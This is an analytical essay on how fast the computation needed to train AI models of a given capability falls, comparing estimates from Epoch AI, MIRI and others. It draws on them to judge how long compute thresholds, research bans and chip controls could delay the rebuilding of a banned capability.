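The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, is that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimated about sixfold. The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the figure between 16-fold and 60-fold. Its author, Aaron Scher, also led the proposal for a halt on large training runs, whose strict limits make most sense if progress is fast.

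A newsletter post, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviews these estimates and several others and settles on tenfold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Main training run only, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated later) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, leaving out those trained on a stronger model's output | 6× | 1–50× |
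| MIRI, 2025 | The cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025, copying allowed | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | A judgement covering all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold joins the lowest and highest of these figures, which measure different things.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time, so it's hard to tell which of the two made a model better. Ho and colleagues separate them by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assume that the capability *C* of a model trained with *F* operations is

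$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *k* is how much capability extra computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They had four models from each of three generations of Llama, and *k* averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays the same while *b* rises by 0.297, ln *F* can fall by 0.297/0.168, so the computation needed falls by a factor of

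$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family alone about twentyfold, and the paper has no explanation for the difference.

Scher avoids this by drawing lines. He sorts models into capability levels using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and picks out each model that reached a level with less computation than any before it. The slope of the line through those models gives the yearly fall in the computation needed. This method is easy to follow, but a few unusual models can distort the result. One level gave a fall of 2.1-fold a year and another gave 30,000-fold. The first model at the second level was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less computation. The gap was so large because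 Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of computation, not because anyone had made a huge discovery that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and a large Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

Scher measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can match a level that someone has reached. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader did it, and can train a small model on the output of a strong one, which is called distillation. In an early example, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but Scher included them because people who want to catch up will use whatever models exist.

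The higher estimates are more relevant to a ban because they better reflect how quickly followers can catch up. But distillation requires output from a stronger model. If a ban prevented developers from ever building that model, or they deleted it before anyone had collected its output, followers couldn't distil from it, and their progress would probably be closer to threefold or sixfold. If developers had sold access to the model for a year before deleting it, plenty of its output would still be in circulation.

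The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. A critic who commented on Scher's post thought his method unreliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up to an existing capability. The critic predicted that the computation needed for one high capability level would fall about 13-fold in the following year, while Scher had predicted 20-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that give threefold or fourfold, but one of them measured the price of running models, not the computation needed to train them, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence.

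Every estimate also relies on test scores, and developers sometimes train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Where followers can copy freely, the best guess seems to be roughly tenfold to twentyfold, though the true figure could easily be a third of that.

### From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn American export rule. A developer could train such a model under the limit Scher and colleagues proposed once 10²⁴ operations were enough. The table shows how long this hundredfold fall would take, using the earlier formula for how long controls last with *C*/*A* set to 100. The last column assumes that restrictions on research halve the speed of progress.

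| Yearly fall | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years if research restrictions halve the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The cost of training a model falls in proportion to the computation needed. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, one chip does about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million and 10²⁴ about $2 million, before counting staff, data and failed attempts.

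The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and that the rate is the same for large and small training runs. Ho and colleagues also make the second assumption, and say they don't have enough data to test it. The calculation also assumes that the compute needed to train a model with the dangerous skill falls as fast as the compute needed for general ability. It may fall faster for hacking, since developers work hard on coding, and more slowly for guiding laboratory work.

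The first model to have a capability may not have needed all the computation its developer used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months later and scored within a point of Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 120 times fewer. Most of that gap probably existed when Grok 4 was trained, because xAI used more computation than it needed. A government that based its threshold on the first developer's training run could therefore find that others can match the model almost at once.

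### What a ban on efficiency research would have to cover

Halving the speed of progress would double all the times in the table, and cutting it to a quarter would quadruple them. Either would add much more time than a government could gain by tightening the limit itself. Whether a ban could slow progress that much depends on where the progress comes from.

Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold improvement each year, training should have become a million times as efficient in that time, yet the two designs aren't very different. Epoch AI offers two explanations, one of which is better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and to text that other models write to teach the skills developers want. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. If better data explains most of the progress,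 a ban on publishing new algorithms would not cover it, and inspectors would also have to look at data suppliers.

The other explanation is that a few inventions help more as training runs grow. One experiment compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. That is a very long extrapolation from small experiments. If it's roughly right, a legal limit on computation would slow progress even without a ban on research, because developers couldn't scale up the next invention of this kind. But the limit would do nothing about the inventions that everyone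 already uses.

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would have officials track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can really advance the field, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. But some researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state might refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories even if it had nothing to hide. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, monitoring researchers would achieve much less.

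Progress would probably be faster in the first year or two after a research ban than in later years, because companies will already know methods they haven't published, and researchers will have published methods that nobody has combined yet.

### How far open-weight models trail

The times in the table matter if large developers obey the ban. If some break it and publish their weights, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a better guide.

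| Ability | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month lag in general ability corresponds to about eight points on Epoch's index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI based its hacking figure on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag in hacking had narrowed.

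These figures probably make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of these may run them badly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar view of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

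Even a one-year lag between the best closed models and open-weight models would be short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. But open-weight developers are mostly companies that have large clusters of chips and that a ban could reach. The lag shows how quickly a capability spreads when governments allow it, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a small group could rebuild the capability if those companies had to stop.

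### From the data centre to the gaming PC

Once somebody has published the weights, the remaining obstacle is the hardware needed to run them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the leading models within a year, faster than Toner's estimate of a couple of years.

A large developer had to train the small model, often with help from a bigger one, before anyone could run it on a gaming PC. A ban that stopped developers from training and releasing these small models would cut off the supply to consumers, apart from the models people had already downloaded.

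### Cheaper models and the cost of a finished task

A model that costs less to train can cost more to use. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests. But it costs more to run, because it writes many more words before answering, at about the same cost per word.

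Across the industry, too, part of the apparent progress in training is a transfer of cost to the user, who pays for longer reasoning each time. Scher finds that the price per word for a given level of ability fell about 37-fold a year on the median measure. He also reports results from Gundlach and colleagues, who measured the cost of completing a whole test and found that it fell only five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for competition between companies and cheaper chips.

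The rising use of computation makes little difference to someone planning a single attack. Scher mentions a study in which AI found ways to exploit software flaws for about $24 each. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a much harder task, in which it gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 some Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily afford either.

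The cost of running a model matters more to a government that wants it to do millions of tasks, such as automated research on new weapons or new AI. That government would need many chips for a long time, which would give inspectors a better chance of finding them.

### Precursors and chips

The recipes for chemical weapons are old too, and people still know how to make more after a stockpile is destroyed. The ban can still work because a state that wants an arsenal needs tonnes of precursor chemicals and a plant that can handle poisonous and corrosive materials. Member states have to declare the relevant chemicals and factories, and inspectors visit them.

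AI chips look like a good thing to control in place of chemical precursors. Only a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and those factories depend on a handful of companies for special memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this concentration should last a while. He thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, because smugglers keep no records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and some chips are in military sites that no government wants to open to inspection. He suggests requiring new chips to verify their location before they will work, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips.

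Every tonne of sarin contains about 220 kilograms of phosphorus, however it is made. A producer who wastes half the precursor can at most double the output with a better recipe. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation needed to train a model with a given capability, though there may be one, and Kembery warns that progress on small models could level off. He also cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years, partly because chips get cheaper.

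Making a chemical agent also uses up the precursor, so inspectors can compare what a factory bought with what it made and sold. Training a model doesn't use up the chips, so sixteen chips in a basement can do twice as much training in two years as in one, and an inspector who later finds them can't tell what they were used to train.

### How long chips could do the job

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. On the assumptions above, those chips could do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, one five-hundredth of the 10²⁶ first needed for the capability. If a good gaming chip does about a tenth as much training work as an H100, it could do about 10²¹ operations a year. The table shows how long it would be before either the 16 H100s or one gaming chip could train the banned model in a year.

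| Yearly fall | 16 unmonitored H100s | One gaming chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

The times for a gaming chip are probably too short, because it has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. The times for the H100s may be too long, since several groups could link their permitted clusters over the internet. Barnett discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to prevent this, or asking internet providers to look for the resulting traffic. He expects controls on computation to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

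So, like controls on precursors for chemical weapons, controls on chips could hinder rebuilding for several years, and perhaps for a decade if governments also slowed research. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect oversight of the largest users of computation to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". By contrast, a state that wants a chemical arsenal still needs the same kinds of ingredients as when the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

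Governments could delay rebuilding by shrinking the cluster that people may keep without monitoring. Cutting the allowance from 16 H100s to four would add about 15 months if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and about seven months if it falls tenfold. But inspectors would then have to track every university laboratory and small company that owned more than four of the chips.
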